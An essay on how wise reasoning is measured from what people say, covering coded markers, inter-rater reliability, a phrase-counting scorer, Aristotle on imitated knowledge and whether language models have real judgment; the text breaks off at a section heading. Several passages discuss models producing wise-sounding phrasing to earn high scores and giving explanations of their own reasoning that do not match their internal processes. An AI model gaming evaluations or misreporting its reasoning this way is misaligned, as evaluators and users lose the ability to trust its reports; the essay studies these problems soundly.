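# Surface Markers of Wise Reasoning and Genuine Wise Judgment

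## How wise reasoning is recognized in what people say

Psychologists use the term "wise reasoning" for a way of thinking about hard problems in which values conflict and no calculation gives the answer. The thinker bears in mind how little they know, how the other people involved see the matter, and how things may change. Researchers mostly cannot observe this thinking directly, so they describe a difficult situation to people, record their answers, and look for signs of wise reasoning, such as an admission of uncertainty or a mention of the other side's interests. A feature of a text that a scorer counts as such a sign is called a marker.

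Suppose a mother asks two friends about her grown children, who are quarrelling bitterly over money. Both friends say that they can't know the whole story, that each child probably has a point, and that feelings may be different in a year. Both advise a compromise now for the sake of the relationship later. The mother then adds that her son has been taking advantage of his sister. One friend withdraws the advice and the other repeats it with the same careful phrases, even though their first answers would have received the same score.

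The quarrel is adapted from *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion article by psychologists and computer scientists (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026). Their wise adviser, Willa, recommends compromise from long experience but would question her usual advice if one child were exploiting the other. On their account, wisdom is for problems that are hard to analyze, for example because the values at stake can't be measured on a common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how things tend to go, and formal procedures. These often conflict ("look before you leap" against "he who hesitates is lost"), so a person also has to find the missing facts, choose among the rules, and check that the result isn't absurd. This supervision is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

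Perspectival metacognition is the skill of managing and integrating several perspectives on a situation, including one's own. Checking a sum is also metacognition, but a sum has a right answer to check against. Johnson and colleagues list six strategies. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know. Scenario flexibility means considering the different ways events could unfold, and context adaptability means noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others. Epistemic deference is a willingness to yield to someone who knows more. Perspective seeking means drawing on several people's views, and viewpoint balancing means recognizing conflicting interests and trying to reconcile them.

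Another of their characters, a cardiologist named Daphne, uses four of these in a single case. She realizes that she does not understand her patient's symptoms (humility) and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history (perspective seeking). She considers whether something unusual about the patient limits how useful the colleague's expertise is (context adaptability), then adopts the colleague's view (deference). Each step depends on the one before, and each could have turned out differently.

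Researchers care about these strategies because they are supposed to lead to good judgment. In the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom*, Grossmann (2024) describes perspectival metacognition as the ability to direct one's thinking to make sound judgments in complex and ambiguous situations. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate describe a field that has shifted from portraying rare sages to studying the processes that support sound judgment under uncertainty. The definition therefore treats good decisions as the goal, but the usual way of measuring wise reasoning doesn't assess them.

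### From an interview to a number

Asking people how wise they are is the simplest way to measure wisdom but works badly, as Grossmann (2012) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Getting Wisdom*. If knowing one's limits is part of wisdom, a high self-rating may come from a wise person or from someone with little self-insight, and the questionnaire can't distinguish the two. The alternative is to have people reason aloud about a problem and score the transcript against coded criteria, which are written definitions that trained raters apply to open-ended answers.

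An influential version of the procedure comes from *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), a paper by Igor Grossmann and colleagues. The dissertation appears to describe the same studies at greater length. The researchers recruited 247 adults in one Michigan county, aged 25 to over 90, and had each read three fictitious newspaper articles about conflicts in countries they did not know. In one, economic growth draws many people from Kyrgyzstan to Tajikistan, where the newcomers try to preserve their customs and the Tajiks want them to assimilate fully. An interviewer summarized the story aloud and asked, "What do you think will happen after that?" The interviewer then asked, "Anything else?" and "Why do you think it will happen this way?"

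In a second study, most of the same people read real letters to the advice column "Dear Abby" about quarrels between siblings, friends and spouses. This time the interviewer also asked what should be done.

The researchers then removed clues to each speaker's age from the transcripts and gave them to trained coders who did not know the hypothesis. The coders rated every answer on six dimensions:

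- taking the perspective of the people in the conflict
- recognizing that things are likely to change
- allowing for more than one way the conflict could unfold
- recognizing uncertainty and the limits of one's own knowledge
- searching for a compromise
- predicting that the conflict will be resolved

These six dimensions partly overlap with the six strategies of Johnson and colleagues. Their later list adds deferring to someone who knows more, and it has no equivalent of the last dimension, which gives credit for making a particular forecast.

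Coders rate answers on six dimensions, using a three-point scale from 1 ("not at all") to 3 ("a great deal"). In the 2012 account, the coders at first gave wise answers low numbers on four of the dimensions, and Grossmann reversed these before pooling so that higher numbers meant wiser answers on all six. *Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa, Izumi and colleagues, 2012) describes the same six dimensions and endpoints. A person's score is the mean across the six dimensions and three stories.

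An invented answer to the Tajikistan story shows how this goes:

> I don't know that part of the world, so I'm guessing. The Kyrgyz parents will want their kids to keep the language, and the Tajiks will worry about losing their own country. By the time there are grandchildren, most of them will speak both languages, and people will fight about it less. But if the jobs dry up, it could turn ugly.

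| Dimension | What counts toward it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perspectives | The parents' wish and the Tajiks' worry | 3 |
| Change | The grandchildren live differently | 3 |
| Several outcomes | A second outcome, in one short sentence | 2 |
| Limits of knowledge | "I don't know that part of the world, so I'm guessing" | 3 |
| Compromise | Nothing; neither side offers the other anything | 1 |
| Resolution | People "fight about it less" | 2 |

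The scores add up to 14, for a mean of 2.33. Another coder could easily give a 2 where this table has a 3, but the answer would still do well, since participants with postgraduate education averaged about 1.7 across the three stories. Deleting the opening sentence would lower the score for limits of knowledge to 1 and the mean to 2.0, without changing the forecast about the grandchildren and the jobs.

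### How far the scores can be trusted

One test of such a scheme is whether two coders give the same answer the same score. Researchers usually report this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Kappas for the six dimensions ranged from .61 to .75 in Grossmann's first study and from .52 to .98 in the second. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion. The procedure also worked reasonably well across countries. When Grossmann and colleagues extended it to Tokyo, a coder from each country scored 50 translated answers from the other, and the coders agreed 80% of the time.

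A single answer is a poor guide to the person who gave it. The same participant's scores on different stories correlated only weakly, on average between .15 and .40 in the first study and between .10 and .29 in the second, so it is better to average over several. People who gave longer answers also scored higher, with a correlation between length and wisdom score of .33 for the conflicts between groups and .22 for the personal ones. This is partly to be expected, since describing two sides of a quarrel takes more words, but it also means that speakers can raise their score just by talking longer. In the comparison with Japan, the researchers controlled for length before analyzing the scores. The main finding, that older Americans scored higher than younger ones, held up in the Michigan studies with length controlled.

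Coders can agree with each other and still count the wrong things, so Grossmann also asked 141 members of a wisdom research network based at the University of Chicago to judge the answers. The 2010 paper describes them as professional counselors and wisdom researchers; the dissertation reports that a little over half were university professors and 6% were consultants. Each read one story and four answers to it, two from participants who had scored about a standard deviation above the mean and two from participants who had scored about a standard deviation below. Without seeing the scores, they picked the wisest answer, the least wise, and the wiser of the remaining two. They ranked the high-scoring answers as clearly wiser for five of the six stories, but their rankings showed no significant difference for the letter about a marriage.

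This is decent evidence that the six dimensions reflect more than one research group's taste. But the evidence is limited because the experts, much like the coders, read transcripts and judged whether they looked wise. Nobody compared the predictions with what happened, and this would have been impossible for the conflicts between groups because the researchers had made those conflicts up.

Language models can now do the work of human coders. In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had several models, including GPT-4, label accounts of a conflict at work from 347 Canadian and American adults, then compared the labels with those of expert human coders. Their labels matched the experts' more than 80% of the time, and the best models had a median kappa of .80. The models did somewhat worse on intellectual humility.

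Those models are old by today's standards, and the practice has since become routine. *AI Coder*, a web tool hosted by the University of Waterloo, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o models to label whether features such as limits of knowledge or willingness to compromise are present in a text. Users can supply examples to improve the labels. The sample sentence for "present" is "I wonder if there's something more going on than what I've been told." It is a fair example of the marker, but a person can write it without reasoning wisely.

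### Marker, thinking and judgment

A marker of wise reasoning, the thinking that may have produced it, and the quality of the judgment reached are easy to confuse. The marker is in the text, where a coder or a model can count it. The second is whether the speaker actually considered what they might not know, and the third is whether the advice or decision was good in that case, and for the right reasons.

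The mother's two friends produced the same markers and gave the same advice, which may have been sound on the facts they had. Their thinking differed, but the difference showed only when a new fact came up. Markers, careful thinking and sound conclusions can also occur in other combinations. A blunt aunt who says "don't lend him another penny" shows no markers and may be right, for reasons she has weighed over thirty years and doesn't bother to explain. Someone else may think the matter through carefully and still decide badly.

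Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, uses herself as an example. After more than twenty years of research on wisdom, she writes, she could probably give an answer to a stranger's problem that coders would score as wise. Yet in family conflicts and endless meetings, she sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. She thinks the scores capture a capacity for wise reasoning about other people's problems, but that acting wisely in one's own life also takes emotional skills that a made-up dilemma hardly calls on. Although she has professional reasons to value such answers, her example suggests that people who give them don't always act wisely.

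The gap between the markers of wise reasoning and the reasoning itself matters more with machines. Johnson and colleagues point out that developers typically train AI systems on their outputs rather than their reasoning, so an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A system trained that way could often reproduce a wise person's decisions without any of the metacognition behind them.

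Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure of something valuable tends to stop tracking it once people start optimizing the measure. A developer who trains a model to score well on markers of wisdom should therefore expect more of the markers but can't assume that the model has become wiser. Some writers have proposed that a very capable AI should aim for extrapolated volition, which is what a person, or humanity as a whole, would want after learning more and reflecting better. Any such proposal needs a way to tell better reflection from worse, and criteria of wise reasoning are a natural candidate.

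How well the markers indicate wise judgment is disputed. Some researchers hold that displayed reasoning is the right thing to judge, since in hard cases a good decision can turn out badly and often nobody can say afterwards what the right answer was. Skeptics reply that a person or a language model can pick up the phrasing of wisdom from examples without learning to judge well, so a high score means little if the speaker has learned what earns one. Others accept this point about phrasing but argue that it doesn't settle the matter for language models, because a system that learned from text may have acquired some of the ability along with the words. They say the way to find out is to test for the ability directly.

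## The case for judging wisdom by displayed reasoning

Researchers who judge wisdom by the reasoning people display start from the problems that call for wisdom. Johnson and colleagues call these problems intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimization can't solve them. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," they write, because every problem would have a correct answer and we would have the information to find it.

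The difficulty has other sources besides values with no common scale and outcomes that nobody can list. The outcome may change what the chooser wants, as having a child often does. Tiny differences at the start may lead to very different results, or the situation may be far outside anyone's experience. For some problems, finding the best answer would take an impossible amount of computing.

Willa has to weigh money against her children's relationship, and Daphne, the cardiologist, has a patient whose symptoms are new to her. Another character, the political consultant Ron, can't foresee everything that might go wrong in a campaign, so he imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what could have caused the loss.

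An examiner has no answer key for such problems, and a few results are a poor substitute for one. Suppose one cardiologist makes the right call in 70% of hard cases and another in 60%. A researcher would need about 350 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ron will never run 350 comparable campaigns, and Willa has only one family. Johnson and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to judge the process behind a decision as well as its outcome.

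Comparing a decision with what wise people have done doesn't avoid this problem. In *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition*, Grossmann and Johnson (2025) argue that copying admired people or relying on habits sometimes helps but often fails when a problem is ill-defined. Willa's usual advice to compromise is a habit of this kind.

### What humility does for the cardiologist

To make a decision about her patient, Daphne can trust her own judgment, trust a knowledgeable colleague, or use a risk-scoring algorithm. Johnson and colleagues call these object-level strategies because each produces a possible answer to the problem itself. She uses metacognition to manage these strategies.

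Because she is humble, the senior doctor asks the junior colleague who knows the patient's history and gets the information she was missing. If his view conflicts with hers, she needs a reason to prefer one of them. Her seniority is a reason to trust her own judgment, but he knows the history, so the choice depends on how well his expertise fits this patient. On this theory, even after adopting his view, she should check what it implies and reconsider if his diagnosis would lead to a treatment that makes no sense for this patient.

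Without humility, Daphne would apply the risk score or her first impression and never learn what her colleague knew. This is why Johnson and colleagues treat humility as part of the skill and not only a sign of it. Similarly, an examiner can take checking the mirrors as evidence of good driving, but it is also part of driving well. If Johnson and colleagues are right, a psychologist who scores humility is measuring a component of wisdom rather than something that merely happens to go with it, such as grey hair.

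Judging the reasoning also helps when raters disagree about values. Two raters may disagree about whether Willa's children should compromise and still agree that an answer ignored the sister's side. Johnson and colleagues think this matters for AI because people differ about which values an AI system should have, and today's values may look wrong later. They suggest that giving AI systems the right reasoning strategies may be more promising than giving them the "right" values. In *How to make wise AI systems*, a University of Waterloo press release about the paper, Grossmann says that breaking wisdom into specific strategies provides a "concrete roadmap" for building such systems.

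### The proposed test

Tests of metacognition in AI mostly measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Johnson and colleagues like the precision of these tests, which let researchers separate how well a model does a task from how well it monitors its own performance. But the tasks are usually well-defined laboratory problems with known answers, so they leave out the situations in which people need wisdom.

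Two other approaches are partial solutions. Researchers could adapt tasks from psychology experiments, changing the content because the originals are probably in models' training data. But most of these tasks record only outcomes and give little context. Experts could also judge the quality of a model's explanations. This suits an evaluation of reasoning, but researchers would need a way to turn the judgments into numbers.

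Their own proposal starts with the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Evaluators would write new, detailed variants of these dilemmas and ask an AI system to reflect on what should happen next. Human raters would score the answers on criteria fixed in advance. Other models could replace the human raters if their scores agreed with the humans'.

For this last option, they cite Stavropoulos and colleagues, whose models mostly agreed with expert coders. But those models labelled people's accounts of conflicts at work, and the agreement may not hold for polished text written by another model. The labels were also somewhat less reliable for intellectual humility, which everything else in Daphne's case depends on.

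Johnson and colleagues also want the test to include problems that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. For example, a property manager might tell an agent that handles their email to send a final notice to a tenant who is behind on rent. The agent then finds an unread message in which the tenant mentions being in hospital, but it doesn't know whether the manager has already made an arrangement with the tenant. In a good answer, the agent would acknowledge that uncertainty, then consider how the notice would affect the manager and the tenant and how easily anyone could undo the damage if sending it was a mistake.

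The scoring would have to change to fit the theory, which holds that wisdom includes knowing when to be humble. Under coded criteria, more humility usually earns more points, whatever the case calls for. But if Daphne recognizes the symptoms at once and the patient needs treatment within minutes, phoning a colleague is a mistake. A test that fit the theory would include cases where the wise answer is short and confident, and would deduct points for hedging in those cases.

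A single total score may also hide too much. In *Wisdom Reconsidered*, a year-long study of 499 adults, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues note that much of the field assumes the features of wisdom reflect one underlying trait, and that this assumption had gone largely untested. If it is false for language models, a system could get a respectable average by describing everyone's viewpoint while being very bad at recognizing what it doesn't know.

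### Can a rater see the process in the text?

Johnson and colleagues give good reasons to care how someone reached a decision, but that doesn't mean a rater can learn this from what the person wrote. When Daphne calls her colleague, her humility changes what she knows and does, but writing "I may be missing something" may not change anything. Recognizing that one may be missing something is part of the skill. The written sentence is only evidence of that recognition, and how strong that evidence is depends on who or what wrote it.

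Their discussion of explanation sets out two opposed views of what people do when they describe their own thinking. On the first, people consciously use strategies and then report what they observed. On the second, the mind is "flat" and contains no hidden store of reasons, so people look at what they did and infer a likely cause. Their metacognition is then "not observable but only inferable" even to themselves. These inferences are often wrong, but stating them can still be useful because it constrains what the person thinks and does later. If the second view is right, even a sincere transcript isn't a record of the reasoning that came before it.

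Johnson and colleagues are more pessimistic about language models. They cite recent work suggesting that models make up explanations instead of examining their own processes. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, describe two arithmetic examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. On a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model correctly reported the steps it had used. It also added 36 and 59 correctly, using several internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. But when researchers asked how it had done the addition, it described steps that didn't match those mechanisms. A rater who saw only the two explanations probably couldn't have told which was accurate.

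New dilemmas stop a model from repeating a memorized answer, but it can still use what it has learned about how good answers sound. Johnson and colleagues warn that in training, an output may please a judge for the wrong reasons, and this warning also applies to their test. One remedy they suggest for training is to reward a model only when its strategy and output are both right, but someone would still have to establish which strategy it used.

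Even when people answer honestly, their responses to a made-up dilemma may be a poor guide to how they act. *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026), which Grossmann co-wrote, argues that hypothetical scenarios leave a gap between competence (what people can do when they imagine a situation) and performance (what they do in real life). Its reason, which is close to Glück's, is that imagined situations lack much of the emotional pressure of real ones.

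Rudnev and colleagues instead asked 633 North Americans and 2,567 adults in rural Honduras about three recent disagreements. Participants chose one freely, then recalled one in which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right, and reported specific things they had done in each. Between 74% and 81% of the variation in humility was within persons, so the same people were much humbler in some disagreements than in others. At 74%, a researcher would need to average about a dozen disagreements to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for a dependable score. These are still self-reports, and people may misremember. But if humility depends this much on the situation, a benchmark with a handful of dilemmas won't provide much evidence about other situations, and a model's behavior as an agent could similarly differ from its essay about a dilemma.

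The premise that hard problems have no answer key also holds for only some of the paper's own examples. Ron's candidate wins or loses, and a later test may show what was wrong with Daphne's patient. One result is too noisy to judge anyone by, but with enough cases a researcher could check whether doctors who consult colleagues as Daphne does make better diagnoses. In Willa's case, though, people could agree about everything that happened to her family afterwards and still disagree about whether the compromise was worth it.

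The case for judging wisdom by displayed reasoning alone is strongest when values conflict. It is weaker when the difficulty is uncertainty that time will resolve, because results can then show whether the reasoning was scored correctly. Johnson and colleagues mention evidence that people with wise metacognition are more cooperative, but people can cooperate without deciding well.

They also doubt that human wisdom is a complete guide to machine wisdom. They argue that much of human metacognition exists to save scarce mental effort, and that a system with more computing power might sensibly work differently. Raters who look for signs of human wisdom could then miss good reasoning that takes an unfamiliar form. The authors think the two kinds of wisdom might just as well converge, and they leave open how people would know if an AI system had become wiser than humans.

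For these reasons, they call benchmarks a crucial start but say that nothing can replace contact with the real world. Because nobody can fully evaluate wisdom in advance, they want AI systems to enter it slowly.

The dilemmas for AI agents come closest to such contact, because an evaluator can watch what the agent does next. If the property manager's agent writes that it may not know the whole situation but then sends the notice without asking, its humility has had no visible effect. An agent that holds the notice and asks the manager has at least done what Daphne did when she consulted her colleague, although a model could learn that asking earns points too.

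## The case that the language of wisdom can be imitated

Skeptics about markers argue that wise talk is easy to copy. Aristotle makes the same argument in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, while trying to explain how people can do what they know to be wrong.

Socrates thought that people can't knowingly act against what is best, and that they do so only out of ignorance. Experience seems to contradict this, since a man may say he shouldn't have another drink while he is pouring it. Aristotle replies that saying this doesn't settle whether the man knows it, at least in the full sense. A drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher and poet Empedocles. Beginners in a science "can string together its phrases, but do not yet know it", because the knowledge has to become part of them and that takes time. Aristotle thinks that when people talk sensibly while acting against their own judgment,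 their words mean no more than an actor's lines.

These speakers fall short in different ways. The drunk may understand the verses well when sober, the beginner has never understood the phrases, and the actor isn't speaking for himself. Glück, the wisdom researcher who sometimes slams doors in family conflicts, is closer to the drunk, because she has the knowledge but loses the use of it when she is angry. A student who memorized the coders' six dimensions the night before an interview would be a beginner, but the student and Glück could both score well.

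Practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for knowing what to do in life, is especially hard to learn from words. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom deals with particular cases, which become familiar only through experience. In subjects whose principles come from experience, he adds, the young "merely use the proper language". A twenty-year-old can learn in a minute that every family quarrel has two sides, but takes longer to learn to notice when a brother is exploiting his sister.

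Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen. Cleverness is admirable if the goal is good and "mere smartness" if it is bad. A wise person needs cleverness but also has to see which goals are worth pursuing, and Aristotle thinks only a good person can. Suppose a con man tells a widow, "I could be wrong about this investment, and you should talk to your children first." A coder scoring this for wise reasoning would count the admission of uncertainty and the suggestion to consult others, but he says both to win her trust. The same sentence can serve a good or a bad purpose, whether or not Aristotle is right that only good people can be wise.

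A sound conclusion doesn't prove wisdom either, since Aristotle points out that people can arrive at the right action by a false argument. People can also be wise without giving reasons. Aristotle advises listening to experienced people's opinions even when they offer no proof, because experience has taught them to see correctly. He would
 take seriously an experienced aunt who says only "don't lend him another penny", though the coders would give her a low score.

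### Does wisdom belong to answers or to people?

In 2004, psychologists argued over whether a version of this problem affected the Berlin wisdom paradigm, a research program led by Paul Baltes. *Wisdom. A metaheuristic (pragmatic) to orchestrate mind and virtue toward excellence* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) describes wisdom as an expert knowledge system about the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning how lives go and how to conduct them. To measure it, the Berlin researchers have people think aloud about problems in planning, managing and looking back on a life.

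Ardelt (2004), in *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System*, objected that the Berlin tests mainly assess intellectual knowledge, and argued that researchers should reserve the word "wisdom" for wise persons. For example, a doctor might be able to explain exactly what dying people need from their families but never visit his own father. He might do very well on a question about a dying relative, but Ardelt would say that he has expertise rather than wisdom.

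Her alternative has cognitive, reflective and affective dimensions, the last of which covers sympathy and compassion. A University of Florida news release, *UF Professor* (2003), reports her view that neither knowledge without self-reflection nor compassion alone leads to wisdom. She also said that becoming wise requires at least a desire to develop as a person. An answer to a hypothetical problem gives little evidence of whether someone has that desire.

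Baltes and Kunzmann (2004) replied for the Berlin group that wisdom can legitimately be studied in several ways. One treats it as a theory of expert knowledge, judgment and advice about difficult and uncertain matters of life. Another, which they consider closer to Asian traditions, looks for it in wise people and what they produce. They argue that wise people "are not wisdom", because wisdom is an ideal that no one fully reaches, and so the second approach can only approximate it.

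This is a fair defense of the Berlin definition. A mother who only wants good advice about her children may not care how her adviser lives, although she would if the adviser were going to manage the family's money. Ardelt's three-dimensional scale is a self-report questionnaire, so it also has the usual weakness of self-ratings.

But even if wisdom is expert knowledge, a person can recite an expert's advice without having the knowledge that produced it, much as Aristotle's beginner recites a science. So the Berlin researchers still need a reason to infer expertise from a good answer. With people they often have one, because it's hard to talk well about many unfamiliar problems without knowing something, but language models make that inference less secure.

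### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) applies the distinction between competence and performance to moral judgment. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained to the UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, that a model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate. It is competent if it produces those outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

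The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say on a given occasion. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that researchers often use competence to explain performance in people. If a woman gives sensible moral advice, the natural explanation is that she understands the situation and cares about the people in it. Sensible advice from a model doesn't show that it has that understanding or concern.

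Freire and colleagues summarize the facsimile problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) attribute this difficulty to the architecture of language models, which does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning in the answer. For example, a model might write that it weighed a tenant's illness against a landlord's claim when it did not.

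People can rationalize too, so the skeptic has to explain why the inference from wise language to wise judgment is weaker for models. The main reason is that models have already been exposed to similar questions and answers. May says that language models have in effect memorized the internet, including the moral test questions human experts have developed, along with the answers and commentary. Hardly anyone who read the Tajikistan story in Grossmann's study had seen thousands of model answers to similar questions.

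Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the point more exact. Let $C$ mean that the speaker is competent and $A$ that the speaker gives a good answer:

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\text{not } C \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose an examiner initially gives a speaker a 50% chance of being competent, and competent speakers answer well 90% of the time. If incompetent speakers answer well only 10% of the time, one good answer raises the probability of competence to 90%. If training on similar text lets incompetent speakers answer well 60% of the time, the same answer raises it only to 60%. These invented numbers illustrate how a transcript that would be strong evidence of competence in a person can be weak evidence of it in a model.

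Asking a model more questions helps less than one might expect. Ten good answers from a person would normally be far better evidence of wise judgment than one, because a bluffer would probably slip up somewhere. But if a model has learned a style that suits every question of a certain kind, its tenth answer adds little evidence to the first. May says this is why Haas and colleagues want new questions that models haven't seen and can't answer well just by guessing what people want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a very strange, complicated set of family relationships.

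Tests made for people also rely on people making familiar mistakes. A teacher can check whether a student understands fractions by asking for 1/2 + 1/3, because a common mistake is to add the tops and the bottoms and answer 2/5. A student who gets this and a few similar sums right probably understands the method. A machine that makes mistakes no student makes might pass the same test and then fail on sums that any passing student could do.

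*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes this idea and concludes that a benchmark designed for humans is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways humans do. The researchers tested models on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and found high rates of what they call potemkins, where a model answers the key questions correctly but doesn't understand the concept. Those models are well behind today's, so the rates may have changed. The condition for a valid test still applies, and nobody has shown that the tests of wise reasoning meet it. Coders can recognize a rambling or self-serving human answer, but they have much less experience of how a fluent model goes wrong.

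May gives an example of an unfamiliar mistake from the *Nature* paper. Models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether the prompt asked for a brief open-ended answer or a multiple-choice one. Wording sways people too, but a person who defended a view in conversation and reversed it on a form would seem very confused. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the underlying worry as a lack of stable commitments beneath the surface form of moral reasoning.

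Readers' impressions are a poor safeguard against imitated wisdom. According to May, recent studies found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even when the human writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. Some researchers took such results as a sign of moral expertise, but May objects that "you can perform well but not understand".

### A scorer that counts phrases

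A scoring system from the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur shows how far what a wisdom measure captures can differ from wisdom. Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025), in *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, wanted an automatic score that didn't depend on self-report. They recruited 100 Indian participants aged 10 to 39, nearly all students, and showed each of them 13 stick-figure drawings of moral dilemmas, including an unclaimed wallet in a public park, a drowning child and a running tap with nobody near it. Participants imagined themselves as a figure marked with question marks, said aloud what they would do, and rated how wise their decision was from 1 to 10.

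The researchers transcribed the 1,300 recordings and searched them for phrases that they took as signs of five components of wisdom:

| Component | Examples from the phrase list |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | "I might be wrong", "it depends" |
| Perspective taking | "if I were in that situation", "from another point of view" |
| Reflectiveness | "I think", "upon reflection" |
| Prosocial orientation | "do the right thing", "call the police" |
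| Reflective empathetic action | "I feel bad", "it breaks my heart" |

The researchers built each component's word list by reading participants' answers and then checking the phrases against theories of wisdom. An answer's score on a component is the share of its words that match the list. The system sorts each score into Low, Moderate or High using fuzzy logic, which lets a score belong partly to a category. It then combines the components with 21 rules. For example, high humility, perspective taking and reflectiveness together give high wisdom. Low scores on both prosocial orientation and empathetic action give low wisdom, whatever else the person said. The final output pairs the wisdom score with the person's confidence in their decisions.

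The system rated 90 people Low, 10 Moderate and nobody High. Kaman and colleagues attribute this to a young sample and deliberately strict criteria, but the criteria are stricter than they suggest. An answer counts as even partly High on a component only if more than 65% of its words come from that component's list. Every rule for high wisdom requires at least two High components, so no single answer can be rated High unless the same words count toward two lists.

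To check the scores, the researchers compared them with established questionnaires. The correlations were .222 with the San Diego Wisdom Scale, .203 with the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale and .220 with a measure of perspective taking. The researchers acknowledge that correlations of this size mean only 4 to 5% shared variance, and they call the study a proof of concept. Even that may overstate the evidence, because they made eleven comparisons and some could look significant by luck. The paper mentions a correction for this, but the printed p-values match uncorrected ones. Applying the standard false-discovery-rate correction to all eleven leaves only one significant result, a correlation of −.31 with extraversion, which was supposed to be unrelated to wisdom.

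The extraversion result may be due to extraverts talking more. In Grossmann's studies, longer answers tended to score higher. Here, every word that isn't on a list lowers the score, including words about the dilemma.

An invented answer to the wallet picture shows the effect:

> I think it depends. I might be wrong, but if I were in that situation, I'd look at it from another point of view. I feel bad for everyone. Upon reflection, I would do the right thing.

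It contains phrases from all five lists, which supply 28 of its 37 words, and it would fit the drowning child or the running tap equally well. Compare it with another answer of 37 words:

> The owner will probably come back this way, so I'd wait on the bench with it until dark. After that I'd leave it with the shop by the gate and put a note where I found it.

This speaker has thought about the owner and has a sensible plan in case the owner doesn't return, but the answer contains none of the phrases printed in the paper. Scored on those phrases, it gets zero on every component, while the empty answer scores above zero on all five and reaches Moderate for perspective taking. Someone who gave either kind of answer thirteen times would still score Low overall. But adding the plan to the empty answer would halve all five component scores and reduce perspective taking to Low.

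A trained coder would probably recognize the empty answer as an imitation, since it doesn't mention anyone's interests or any possible outcome. The skeptic can reply that a better imitation would include both. A model trained on many discussions of lost property can mention the anxious owner, the risk of handing the wallet to the wrong person and the chance that someone is already coming back for it. It can also express uncertainty about which of these applies. Better scoring would exclude the crudest imitations, but more detailed ones would be harder to detect.

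This reply has a limit, because an imitator who keeps fooling a good coder must find the considerations that matter in each new case, which is part of judging well. The skeptic then needs evidence about how the answer was produced, because its content no longer lets a coder detect the imitation.

### From possible imitation to actual imitation

Aristotle's drunk and a sober scholar can recite the same verses, so the recitation doesn't show which of them is speaking. Likewise, a wise-sounding answer doesn't establish that the person or model giving it has wise judgment, but it doesn't establish that they lack it either. The skeptic's argument shows that markers can appear without wise judgment and gives reasons to discount them more heavily in models, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In the calculation above, even the weaker evidence made competence somewhat more likely.

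A model's mistakes need similarly careful interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one success doesn't establish a capacity and one failure doesn't rule it out. A model may fail a test of whether it can track someone's false belief because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations show that it can do the task. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because people often get instructions and practice trials before a test, while models get neither. Researchers who ignore such differences may dismiss a capacity because a machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this error "anthropodenial" in the case of animals.

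May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, but he says future ones might, and he wants tests that could detect it. Aristotle's beginners are a reason to take that possibility seriously, because they start by stringing together phrases they don't understand, and some of them go on to learn the science.

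## The case that language models have more than the surface

A system can better predict the next word in a letter about a family quarrel if it has learned what such quarrels are about. This is the basic reason to think language models learned some judgment along with the wording of wisdom. People who hold this view also argue that some reported failures result from how the models were tested.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in detail that language models have more than the surface markers of wise reasoning. They write that, until recently, researchers widely believed a machine would need a programmed moral theory, lessons from people's choices, or some equivalent of human moral learning to reason morally. But they say that training on internet text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback, was enough to produce some degree of moral reasoning.

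They divide moral reasoning into four abilities. Suppose Willa's son is taking advantage of his sister. A good adviser notices this, sees that it makes an equal compromise unfair, weighs the unfairness against keeping the family together, and gives advice consistent with that judgment. A model could be good at the first two steps and bad at the last two, so evidence for one ability isn't automatically evidence for the others.

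### Scores on the psychologists' tasks

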